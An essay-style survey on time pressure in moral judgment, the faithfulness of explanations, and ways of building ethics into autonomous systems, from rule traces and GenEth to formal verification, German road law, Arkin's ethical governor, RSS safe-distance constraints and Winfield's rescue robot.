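*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies used time limits or delays, distracting tasks, tasks that tired people out beforehand, or prompts to think more or less carefully. The pooled effect was g = 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12. The measure g is the difference between the groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, and it is positive when the difference is in the direction Greene's theory predicts. By convention, a g of 0.2 counts as small. There were signs that small studies with unwelcome results had gone unpublished, and a standard correction for this lowered the estimate to −0.02.

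The pooled effect was only 0.05 for the hard cases of killing by hand that Greene recommends, which weakens the possible objection that many of these studies used the wrong dilemmas. Supporters of the theory might also object that the time limits and distractions often failed to stop people from reasoning. Studies that confirmed that their method had worked gave an effect of 0.11, which was statistically significant but not clearly different from the rest. Rehren also found larger effects, of about 0.15, among students and among Europeans, and Suter and Hertwig's participants were both. Rehren points out that nothing in the theory predicts these larger effects.

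Time pressure therefore seems to have little average effect on people's answers to these dilemmas, although a small effect remains possible. The average could still hide larger effects. Most of the variation was between results from the same study, and in the experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, time pressure raised approval in the footbridge case and, if anything, lowered it in the lifeboat case.

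### Worse, or only different

Suter and Hertwig's hurried students were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. A utilitarian would say that they judged worse, and many Kantians would say that they judged better. Even a large effect of time pressure would therefore not show that hurried judgments are worse without a view about which answer is right.

Time pressure does seem to make people answer worse when a question has an agreed answer. To check that their time limits worked, Tinghög and colleagues ran a separate session in which people imagined drawing a jellybean from one of two bowls and winning money if it was coloured. One bowl held 100 beans, 9% of them coloured, and the other held ten, 10% of them coloured. With 7 s to answer, 33.8% of people picked the larger bowl, where the chance of winning is lower, compared with 18.3% of those who had to wait 20 s. Moral emergencies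 often involve this sort of comparison, such as a small chance of killing a pedestrian against a larger chance of bruising a passenger. Someone in a hurry may therefore choose badly because they misjudge the risks, even if their values haven't changed.

Hurry can also make people careless. Quinlan and Cohen object that researchers label each answer "utilitarian" or "deontological" and then treat the label as evidence of how the person reasoned. An even split between the two answers might mean that half the participants reasoned in each way, or that they were all guessing. In Suter and Hertwig's study, the hurried students approved of killing by hand 48% of the time, which is close to what guessing would produce. Guessing cannot be the whole explanation, since their answers to the side-effect dilemmas did not move towards 50%, but it may account for some of the apparent change in moral outlook.

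There is less evidence that time pressure makes people selfish. Tinghög and colleagues also had participants choose between keeping a small sum and giving it to charity. People who had to choose within 7 seconds gave it away 44.1% of the time, and people who had to wait before choosing gave it away 46.3% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

It is unclear how far any of this carries over to real emergencies. Quinlan and Cohen discuss an experiment in which participants believed that five mice would receive a painful but non-lethal electric shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to divert it to a single mouse. In the laboratory, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only read about the situation said they would. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas on a questionnaire did not predict what they did in the laboratory.

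The timescales also differ. Suter and Hertwig's hurried students answered in just under 3 s on average, after spending nearly half a minute on the story. The car in the earlier example has 0.79 s to detect the pedestrian, decide and start braking. A driver with that little time probably reacts without making the kind of judgment these experiments measure, and whether she reacts well depends on her habits and how fast she was driving.

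### The reasons people give afterwards

Autrey's explanation is convincing, but people can be sincere and still mistaken about why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair. When asked why, they talked about quality. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

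According to Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, automatic emotional responses produce most moral judgments, and people usually reason afterwards to justify them. Part of the evidence is *moral dumbfounding*, in which people cannot defend a judgment but keep it anyway. In Haidt's best-known example, an adult brother and sister have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and neither is harmed. Many people say this is wrong because of the risk of inbreeding or emotional damage. When the interviewer reminds them that the story rules out both, they run out of reasons but still say it is wrong. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Royzman and colleagues (2015) found that many participants did not believe the siblings would really come to no harm. Those participants may have given their true reasons the first time.

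Choice-blindness experiments are harder to dismiss. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people rated their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey. As they turned the page, a hidden slip of paper came off and left two of their ratings beside statements with the opposite meaning. The researchers then asked them to read these answers aloud and explain them. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. Their explanations could not describe what had led them to those views, because they had not held them.

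None of this means that people never know why they acted. The stockings gave shoppers no real reason to prefer one pair, and the moral survey relied on a trick. But it does mean that a fluent and sincere explanation is weak evidence that the reasons in it caused the judgment. In the terms used here, people often give explanations that are not faithful, without lying. (Reasons that language models state raise a similar doubt.)

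How much this matters depends on why someone wants the explanation. To judge whether Autrey did the right thing, we only need to know that a man was about to die and Autrey could save him, not whether he acted on that thought or by reflex. But suppose a manager rejects a job applicant because of her accent and sincerely believes the reason was her lack of experience. Her lack of experience might even justify the rejection. The next applicant with that accent will still face the same prejudice, and an employer who believes the manager's explanation will not look for it. Anyone who wants to predict or correct later decisions needs a faithful explanation, especially when a machine makes the same kind of decision every day.

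### A designer is not in the driver's position

Courts in many common-law countries judge a driver's choice more leniently if she made it in a sudden emergency that she did not cause. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids point out, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), that whoever programs a car for emergencies is in a very different situation. A driver reacts alone and in an instant, whereas the people who decide how a car should respond do so long beforehand, usually in a group, and can consult lawyers, regulators and the public. This difference matters if a carmaker claims the same leniency for its software. Nyholm and Smids also note that trolley cases stipulate exactly what each choice will cause, but a carmaker has to work with probabilities.

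The response the designers choose goes into every copy of the car. If one driver tends to swerve towards the pavement when she panics, she endangers only the few people near her at the time. The same tendency in a carmaker's software would affect people wherever its cars drive. A carmaker has more time to decide than any driver, and this wider effect gives it a stronger reason to use that time.

Designers can think for months about emergencies with a motorcyclist close behind, but they can't know in advance whether one will be there, whereas the driver can see the motorcyclist but has no time to think. Hare's two levels fit this division fairly well, with the designers doing the critical thinking and the car applying the resulting principles. The fit is imperfect because Hare expected people to return to critical thinking when their principles conflict, and a car with 0.79 s may not be able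 to.

The comparison between a stored response and a trained intuition also depends on how each was acquired. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agree that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the expert works in a regular environment and has had enough practice with good feedback. Experienced drivers meet these conditions for ordinary braking, because they brake many times a day and see at once whether they braked enough. Hardly any meet them for a choice between hitting a pedestrian and endangering a passenger, which most drivers never face. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene compares automatic moral responses to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in the conditions they suit, and argues that people should rely on such responses less when a problem is unfamiliar.

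A learned system could have more of the right experience than any person, since it might go through a million simulated emergencies and receive a score after each one. But its designers choose what the score measures. If it counts collisions and ignores near misses that terrify cyclists, the system gets no feedback about frightening people. Simulated pedestrians may also behave more predictably than real ones. A machine that applies a rule its programmers wrote but never tested has had no feedback at all, so it shares only speed with an expert's intuition.

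### Whether machines owe more explanation than people

If people often misreport their own reasons, it may seem unfair to demand faithful explanations from machines. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that critics of opaque software apply a double standard.

1. People owe an explanation of a decision in terms of their reasons, such as what they believed and what they were trying to do, and not in terms of what happened in their brains.
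2. Even these explanations are often unreliable, yet institutions let people make important decisions.
3. Machines can provide explanations of the same kind that are about as reliable.
4. Nothing else about machines justifies asking more of them.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard for two kinds of situation, with automated transport among the settings they consider. They must therefore reject at least one premise of the argument that machines owe no more explanation than people do.

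Premise 1 is right about everyday life, where nobody asks for a brain scan. But after a serious crash, investigators look beyond a driver's stated reasons. They may test her blood for alcohol, check her eyesight and obtain her phone records. So a demand to inspect a car's software after a crash may hold the car to the same standard as a human driver, not a stricter one. Software is easier to inspect because investigators can copy it, rerun it with the pedestrian half a metre to the left and see what changes, without invading anyone's privacy.

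The psychological evidence supports premise 2, but it is not clear that this helps the case for machines. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) accept that their objections to opaque software also apply to people to some extent. They argue that this does not excuse opaque software, because there is a third option, a predictive model simple enough for people to inspect. In many fields, they say, such models do about as well as opaque ones and often better than human experts. This is a good reply for decisions about loans or bail, but it is less helpful for a car that has to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, where a model with a few inputs is not an obvious substitute.

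Premise 3 is doubtful for systems whose internal workings differ a lot from human thought. When a driver says "I thought he was going to stop", listeners can use what they know of other people to guess what she would have done if the pedestrian had been a child. They can infer much less from "the car classified him as stationary", since the pattern on the next pedestrian's coat might make the same software classify him differently. Grant and colleagues add that if people have even modest insight into what they are responding to, that is a morally relevant difference from an opaque machine.

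Premise 4 seems the weakest. A company can install the same software in thousands of cars, so an undetected fault may harm many more people than one bad driver would. Some critics of opaque systems argue for this reason that machines should meet a stricter standard. Zerilli and others object to this argument, and large institutions do sometimes train thousands of employees to make the same mistake. But those institutions then owe an explanation of the training too. The designers' lack of time pressure also weakens the premise. Autrey could not have prepared a justification before he jumped, whereas a carmaker has months to prepare one before it sells a car.

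On balance, a higher standard looks justified for decisions that designers settle in advance and then copy widely. The extra explanation would mostly cover what they installed and how they tested it. Zerilli and colleagues could still be right that nobody needs a full trace of the computations behind each ordinary stop.

### How observers read a machine's speed

People who learn of a decision also draw conclusions from how long it took. In two experiments reported in *How quick decisions illuminate moral character* (Critcher, 2013), observers thought worse of a person who quickly decided to do something immoral than of one who hesitated first, and they saw a person who quickly decided to do the right thing as especially good. They took speed as a sign of certainty, and certainty as a sign of unmixed motives. Autrey would probably have seemed less admirable if he had paused on the platform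 to work out the odds.

In *Machine Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2020), Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan considered how people might respond to machines that seem to think fast or slow. Adelle Yang's *Reverence over Rapidness*, a talk summary, provides some evidence from twelve preregistered experiments with 6,971 participants. People appreciated an AI system more when it took longer over moral trade-offs than over non-moral trade-offs with the same structure. This effect held for trolley problems and ordinary resource allocation decisions, but disappeared when the slower decision involved no moral issue or no trade-off. That may explain why Critcher's observers admired speed, since his cases had a right option and a wrong one, while in a trade-off somebody loses whatever is decided.

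The preference did not depend on the consequences of the decision, even when slowness led to a worse outcome. Yang attributes it mainly to an intuition about what good moral decision-makers are like, which people extend to machines, rather than to a belief that the slower system had decided better. This intuition may be reasonable for people, because someone who hesitates over a painful choice may be thinking about the person who will lose, but software might be slow because of its network connection. A company could even add a pause after its program had finished deciding, and people would probably think better of the program although its decisions were the same. The pause would be misleading but otherwise harmless for a loan application, whereas half a second of it would add 7 m to the braking car's stopping distance.

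## Ethics written as explicit rules

Premise 5 of the argument that the demands conflict was that a stored response gives no usable reasons. Explicit rules are the clearest counterexample, because a program that follows them can record its reasons as it decides, whereas a person explaining a split-second decision has to reconstruct it afterwards and may get it wrong.

### Three rules and a trace

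A simple rule-based program works in four steps. It turns sensor readings into a list of facts, then finds every rule whose conditions match those facts. If the matching rules require incompatible actions, it follows the one with the highest priority. Finally, it carries out the action and keeps a record, called the *trace*, of the rules it used.

Suppose that the car in the earlier example has three rules, in this order of priority:

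1. *Person*: if an object in the path has at least a 0.5 probability of being a person, brake at 7 m/s².
2. *Follower*: if a vehicle is less than 10 m behind, brake at no more than 4 m/s².
3. *Obstacle*: if an object in the path is probably not a person, brake at 3 m/s².

The pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead while a motorcyclist is 8 m behind.

| Step | Trace |
| --- | --- |
| Facts | Speed 14 m/s; object in path at 25 m, probability of a person 0.8; motorcycle 8 m behind |
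| Person | Matches: brake at 7 m/s² |
| Follower | Matches: brake at no more than 4 m/s² |
| Obstacle | Does not match |
| Conflict | Person against Follower; Person has priority |
| Action | Brake at 7 m/s² |

With a response time of 0.5 s, the car stops 4 m short of the pedestrian. If the designers had put Follower first, the car would have braked at 4 m/s² and hit the pedestrian at 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). The designers made the moral decision when they ordered those two rules, long before the car reached the street.

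The program only has to compare a few numbers, which takes an ordinary processor far less than a millisecond, and writing the trace adds very little time. The trace is also a faithful explanation of how the program got from the facts to the action, because it lists the steps the program actually took.

But a fixed order ignores degree. Person overrides Follower whether the probability of a person is 0.5 or 0.99, and whether the motorcyclist is 9 m or 2 m behind. Designers could write extra rules for such combinations or look for a principle that accounts for degree.

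### Deriving a principle from ethicists' cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have looked for principles of this kind. They start from W. D. Ross's idea of *prima facie duties*, which are obligations that a person should meet unless a stronger one overrides them. Ross's idea doesn't settle which duty is stronger in a given case, so the Andersons have a program learn this from cases on which ethicists agree. Anderson, Anderson and Armen tried this in 2006 on a medical dilemma with three duties, which could combine in 18 ways. Four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest.

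*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a more general version. One of its examples is a car that can take control from its human driver. An ethicist gives each action a positive number for how far it satisfies a duty or a negative number for how far it violates it. In one of the six training cases, a person is in front of the car, the driver can't change lanes and has not begun to brake, and there is little time left.

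| Duty | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The correct answer is for the car to take control. In another case, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car should not intervene.

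The learning algorithm starts with a principle under which all actions are equally good. It then raises the minimum differences that the principle requires, until the principle no longer endorses any choice that the ethicists rejected. If this also excludes a choice that they accepted, the algorithm adds another clause to cover it. From the six cases it produced five clauses, and one action is preferable to another if it meets any of them:

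- It is better at staying in lane by at least 1.
- It is better at preventing collisions by at least 1.
- It is better at preventing imminent harm by at least 1.
- It is better at keeping to the speed limit by at least 1, and worse at preventing imminent harm by no more than 1.
- It is worse by no more than 1 on each of lane, autonomy, speed limit and imminent harm.

When a person is in front of the car, taking control satisfies only the clause about imminent harm, so that clause explains the decision. A reviewer can also look up the cases that produced the clause and who judged them. The trace of the three-rule car shows that Person outranks Follower, but it doesn't show why or link to any judged cases.

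The principle has a serious fault, however. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and taking control from her would steer the car back. Taking control meets the lane clause because it is better at staying in lane, while leaving her in control meets the harm clause because it is better at preventing imminent harm. Each action therefore counts as preferable to the other, which in this scheme makes them equally good. Anderson and Anderson accept that so few cases cannot cover everything. Entering this one would force the algorithm to revise the lane clause, but somebody has to think of the case first.

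Five ethicists tested the principles by answering 28 questions about medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the system's 123 times out of 140 (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 60% of the questions were training cases and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four ethicists' answers matched the system's 95 times out of 112 (85%).

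The test also did not cover whether a car could work out the scores from its sensors. Anderson and Anderson leave that task to other parts of the system.

### What a proof can cover

Twenty-eight questions cover only a sample of the decisions a system might make. *Formal verification* aims to prove that a system meets a precise requirement in every case. Its most popular form is *model checking*, in which a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach.

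Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster applied this to ethical choices. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* describes their prototype program for an unmanned aircraft, which compares its possible plans and carries out the most ethical one. They returned to the subject in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016).

Suppose that an aircraft is running out of fuel and has three possible landing places. Landing in a field would endanger walkers, landing in a farmyard would damage somebody's barn, and landing in a lake would destroy the aircraft. The designers rank harm to people as worst, then damage to other people's property, then loss of the aircraft. The program should therefore choose the lake if it can, otherwise the farmyard, and the field only if it has no alternative. There are seven combinations in which at least one place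 is within reach, and a model checker can check them all. Dennis and colleagues verified a property of this kind for their prototype: the program behaves unethically only when it has no more ethical plan available.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) extended the approach to a robot with an "ethical governor", a component that predicts the outcome of each possible action and removes the less ethical options.

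These proofs take the ranking as given. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes the result as showing that the program selects the most ethical plan "according to a specified policy". If the designers had ranked the aircraft above the walkers, a model checker could prove just as well that the program obeys that ranking. The proofs also assume that the program has the right information about who is in the field. Fisher explains in his workshop slides that verifying the decision-making part establishes what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers full verification of complete, complex systems unrealistic, partly because some of their components do not use explicit symbols.

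Even so, a limited proof is useful for accountability. Engineers complete it before the aircraft flies, so it doesn't slow decisions in flight. If the aircraft later lands among walkers when it could have reached the lake, and the software matches the model, investigators can rule out the selection step as the cause. They can then focus on why the lake was missing from the list of plans, or why the program had no record of the walkers.

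### A priority order in German law

Germany has put a priority order for accidents into its Road Traffic Act. The relevant amendment came into force on 28 July 2021, according to slides by Sesing (2021). As enacted, section 1e(2) requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its purpose is to avoid and reduce damage.
- If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it takes account of how important those interests are, and protecting human life has the highest priority.
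- If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), still lists sections 1d to 1l as the law for such vehicles on 28 May 2026. The Bundestag had passed another amendment that March, and the research service describes the bill's change to the rules on automated driving as a simplification of terms. The law firm CMS's guide, *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, also gives the ban on ranking lives by personal characteristics as current law.

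If the pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop, but the car can scrape along an empty parked van instead, the answer under the statute is clear because it ranks life above property. If the alternative is to endanger the motorcyclist, both options put a person at risk. The carmaker may not favour the younger person, but this ranking does not settle which of the two to protect. CMS notes that the law does not expressly prohibit quantitative assessments, so a carmaker might be free to compare how many people each option endangers. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

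The statute gives life the "highest priority" only when harm is unavoidable. Without that condition, a car could almost never drive, because almost every journey carries some risk to life. In the earlier example, whether harm is unavoidable depends on the car's response time.

A rule in law need not be written as a rule in the software, either. Sesing summarises the older requirements for highly automated cars as compliance with the traffic rules, "no matter how". Section 1e(2) likewise sets out what the equipment must be able to do. A carmaker might satisfy it with a learned system that contains no explicit rule about human life, and a court would then have no record of rules being applied to examine.

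### Gaps, vague words and wrong facts

Rules can conflict, but they can also fail to cover a situation. None of the car's three rules covers a police officer waving it onto the pavement to let an ambulance through. Under a general rule in German law, a car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a minimal-risk condition, for example by stopping at the roadside. This is sensible when stopping is safe, but less helpful when hard braking endangers the motorcyclist.

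Many rules also contain words that require judgment. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, discusses whether lethal autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war. One of these laws requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths in operations at sea or in the air. Schieman points out that this rule could be very restrictive or permissive, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets.

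The same is true of "danger" on a road. The Follower rule uses a distance of 10 m instead, so the program needs no judgment to apply it. But the designers used judgment to choose 10 m, and the threshold is crude. A heavy lorry 11 m behind may be more likely to hit the car than a motorcycle 9 m behind, yet only the motorcycle triggers the rule. A reviewer therefore needs to know why the designers chose 10 m, but the trace does not record their reasons.

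A worse problem arises when the program's facts are wrong. Suppose the pedestrian is carrying a large cardboard box, and the camera software puts the probability of a person at 0.3. The Person rule no longer matches but the Obstacle rule does, so the car brakes at 3 m/s² and hits the pedestrian at 9.4 m/s (34 km/h). The trace is as clear as before and correctly shows how the program got from its facts to its action, so someone who reads only the trace could conclude that the car behaved properly. The error happened earlier, probably in a neural network that nobody can read as a list of rules.

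Designers can respond to each failure by adding a rule, but long lists are difficult to understand. Three rules form three pairs that might conflict, and 300 rules form 44,850. Schieman mentions that a computer operating system may contain around 100 million lines of code. Each line is an explicit instruction, but that doesn't make the whole program readable. The trace of a single decision might still be short, so people can sometimes see how a system reached a decision even if they couldn't have predicted it from the rules.

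A processor can get through a long list of rules quickly, since it can check 300 distances almost instantly. Conditions that require a prediction, such as "if swerving would endanger somebody", are slower to check.

### Whether morality can be codified

Some philosophers think no list of rules, however long, could be adequate. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post by John Danaher, explains an argument about autonomous weapons that Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made that year.

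1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can reduce moral judgment to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can reduce moral judgment to such a list.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

Premise 2 has well-known defenders. John McDowell argued in 1979 that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He thought that however subtle the code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgment relies on general principles at all. Even philosophers who favour rules, such as the rule consequentialist Brad Hooker, accept that it can take judgment to tell whether a rule applies.

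Danaher finds premise 2 plausible but too uncertain to settle what anyone should build. He also doubts premise 1, because a machine might learn moral distinctions from examples without anyone writing them down. He may be right, but this would not defend explicit rules, since a machine that learned this way may have no readable list of principles.

Danaher's other main objection, which Purves and colleagues also discuss, is that a machine without moral judgment might still behave better than a person who has it. He imagines a soldier with sound judgment who selects morally inappropriate targets 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the situation, and a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons but selects such targets only 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues reply that just war theory requires combatants to act for the right reasons, but they accept that a large enough improvement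 in conduct could outweigh their objection. The reply has much less force for cars, because few people would prefer a driver who acts for better reasons but hits more pedestrians.

The Andersons' work suggests instead that a machine with a narrow job needs only part of a moral code. They expect ethicists to agree on many of the cases such machines will face, and say machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. McDowell was writing about an adult's whole moral outlook, most of which a medication reminder system doesn't need. So even if premise 2 is true, a short list of rules could be good enough for a particular task.

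How well explicit rules work depends on how often the unexpected happens and on whether the machine can tell when a case falls outside its rules. The second condition is hard to meet because recognizing an unusual situation may require the judgment that the rules were meant to replace. A driver swerving to avoid a child is not a very unusual case, yet the six-case principle gives the wrong answer with no indication that it has failed. German law narrows the task by allowing autonomous vehicles to operate only in approved areas, but people there can still step out from between parked vans.

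## Ethics as constraints on a planner

A rule only covers situations that its designers foresaw, at least in outline. A *planner* is software that generates possible actions, such as different ways to steer and brake over the next few seconds, predicts the result of each, and picks one, so it depends less on its designers' foresight. Designers can build ethics into a planner by adding constraints. The planner then takes the highest-value action that satisfies every constraint, where "value" might mean progress, comfort or whatever else the machine is for.

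### A limit or a price

Suppose that a car is stuck behind a cyclist and has three options, with invented numbers for the risk of injuring the cyclist.

| Option | Time saved | Risk to the cyclist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overtake closely | 20 s | 3 units |
| Overtake with a wide gap | 12 s | 1 unit |
| Stay behind | 0 s | 0 units |

If no action may impose more than 2 units of risk, the planner has to rule out the close pass. It takes the wide one, which saves more time than staying behind. Designers could instead subtract a penalty for harm, say 5 s for each unit of risk. The close pass, the wide pass and staying behind then score 5, 7 and 0, so the planner makes the same choice. But a large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty. If the passenger is late and the designers count the time saved double, the scores become 25, 19 and 0, and the planner passes the cyclist closely. A planner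 with the constraint would still take the wide pass.

Programmers sometimes use the word "constraint" for a penalty. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that crosses a grid and loses 4 points for each move and 50 for each constraint it violates. If we ignore the random errors in its movement, the best policy is to obey a constraint when the detour takes 12 extra moves (48 points) and to break it when the detour takes 13 (52 points). If a carmaker announced that its cars were "constrained" not to endanger cyclists, people would want to know whether this was a strict rule or a penalty that a long enough detour could outweigh.

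A true constraint has a different weakness. It does nothing to reduce risk further once the risk is below the limit. If the close pass carried 1.9 units of risk, the planner would choose it over the wide pass to save 8 seconds. Designers can deal with this by combining a limit with a penalty.

### Vetoing an action at run time

An early example of a run-time check is the *ethical governor* that Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed for armed robots and tested in simulation in the late 2000s. It sits between the weapons and the software that proposes an attack.

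1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements such as "the target is near a hospital".
2. It compares these statements with prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the mission's rules require the attack. If they don't, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition or causing too much other damage. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

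A governor can veto a proposed action or replace it with another. In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, the target was a convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a bomb release point that would spare both buildings, though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

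The governor reports which prohibition caused a veto, which faithfully explains the veto even if the software that proposed the attack is opaque. The report doesn't explain the actions the governor allows. Robohub's *Ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges* outlines a design in which a robot's ordinary controller chooses among the actions that pass a safety check. If that controller is a neural network, people may know why the check rejected a left turn but not why the controller chose a right turn from the remaining actions.

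Arkin's design assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately, which is a large assumption in a war. But a weapon can always satisfy every prohibition by holding its fire. A car moving at 14 m/s has no such neutral option, because it keeps driving if its software does nothing.

### Buying time with distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of constraints for driving developed by engineers at Mobileye, then part of Intel. They published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) to express the legal duty to take reasonable care in mathematics. RSS starts from five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others have not given it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

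For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they calculate the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes a bad case, in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a during its response time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

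Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s².

| Response time | Rear car, before braking | Rear car, braking | Front car, braking | Smallest safe gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 s | 10.4 m | 57.8 m | 25 m | 43 m |
| 1.0 s | 21.5 m | 66.1 m | 25 m | 63 m |
| 1.5 s | 33.4 m | 75.0 m | 25 m | 83 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds about 4 m to the distance the car needs to stop. That is twice the distance it covers in that time at 20 m/s, because the car may still be speeding up during the delay and would then need more room to brake.

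Designers can therefore give the planner more time by having the car keep a larger gap or drive more slowly. According to the formula, a planner that needs 1.5 s is as safe as one that needs 0.5 s if the car stays 83 m behind the car in front. It would also be safe with the 43 m gap if both cars drove at about 11 m/s (40 km/h). But traffic would then be sparser or slower. If cars are 5 m long, a lane at 20 m/s carries about 1,500 cars an hour with 43 m gaps and about 800 with 83 m gaps. Human drivers might also pull into an 83 m gap, and the car would lose the extra time. The half-hidden pedestrian is a harder case, because the car cannot keep its distance from someone it has not detected, so only a lower speed helps.

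The check is a line of arithmetic, because the difficult reasoning took place in advance. When the gap becomes too small, the car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front if that car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a proof in theorem-proving software and a way to generate program code for which the proof still holds. This is strong transparency before the decision, although a real car may not behave as the model does.

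RSS also avoids contradictory demands. The car checks its distance from each vehicle ahead, and every unsafe gap caps its acceleration, so it can obey all the caps by obeying the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this method would fail if a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind. It might then have to accelerate and brake at once, and to resolve the conflict it would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes more computation.

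In return for this consistency, RSS makes the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance. The car in the earlier example could brake at full force with a motorcyclist 8 m behind, and under this rule the motorcyclist would be responsible for any collision. Most courts might agree, but the injury would be just as serious. RSS aims to guarantee only that the car does not *cause* accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no car could guarantee that nobody gets hurt. On a busy motorway, a car with others on every side can do nothing to stop one of them from hitting it, and a car that avoided all such situations would have to stay parked. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the result as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. The permission is as much a moral choice as the obligation, because it allows the car to impose some risk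 on others.

### A robot that wavered

RSS leaves little work for run time. The robot in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) does much more, because it predicts the consequences of its actions while it moves. In the paper's example, a person is walking towards a hole. If the robot stands still, it stays safe but the person falls in, a danger of 0 for the robot and 10 for the person. If it moves ahead and to the right, the two collide, a danger of 4 for each. When the robot's choice affects the person's safety, it may only take an action that is least dangerous for the person, even if it puts itself at risk.

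In the experiments, the hole was virtual and other small robots played the people. Every 0.5 s, a laptop linked to the rescuing robot simulated the robot's options. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 s of events in each interval, enough to compare about 30 actions looking 10 s ahead. Looking 20 s ahead would have reduced this to about 15 actions.

The rescuer succeeded every time when one robot was heading for the hole. When two were, it saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs (19 runs) and both in 9% (3 runs), so it saved neither in 14. Winfield and colleagues describe only one failed run in detail, so it is unclear whether wavering caused all 14 failures. In that run the rescuer detected danger to both robots after 5.7 s, could not decide between them, and had missed its chance to save either by 10.5 s. Winfield's blog post *On internal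 models part 2 ethical robot* (2014) refers to "really great dithering" in a failed run.

The two robots started at equal distances from the hole, so neither had a stronger claim to rescue. The prediction software started afresh every half-second, with no memory of its last choice. Any small movement could presumably switch its choice from one robot to the other and back again, and nothing committed the rescuer to finishing a rescue it had begun. The rescuer did better when chance broke the tie, for example when one robot started slightly earlier and the software detected that danger first. Starting afresh also let the rescuer correct its prediction errors as it got closer.

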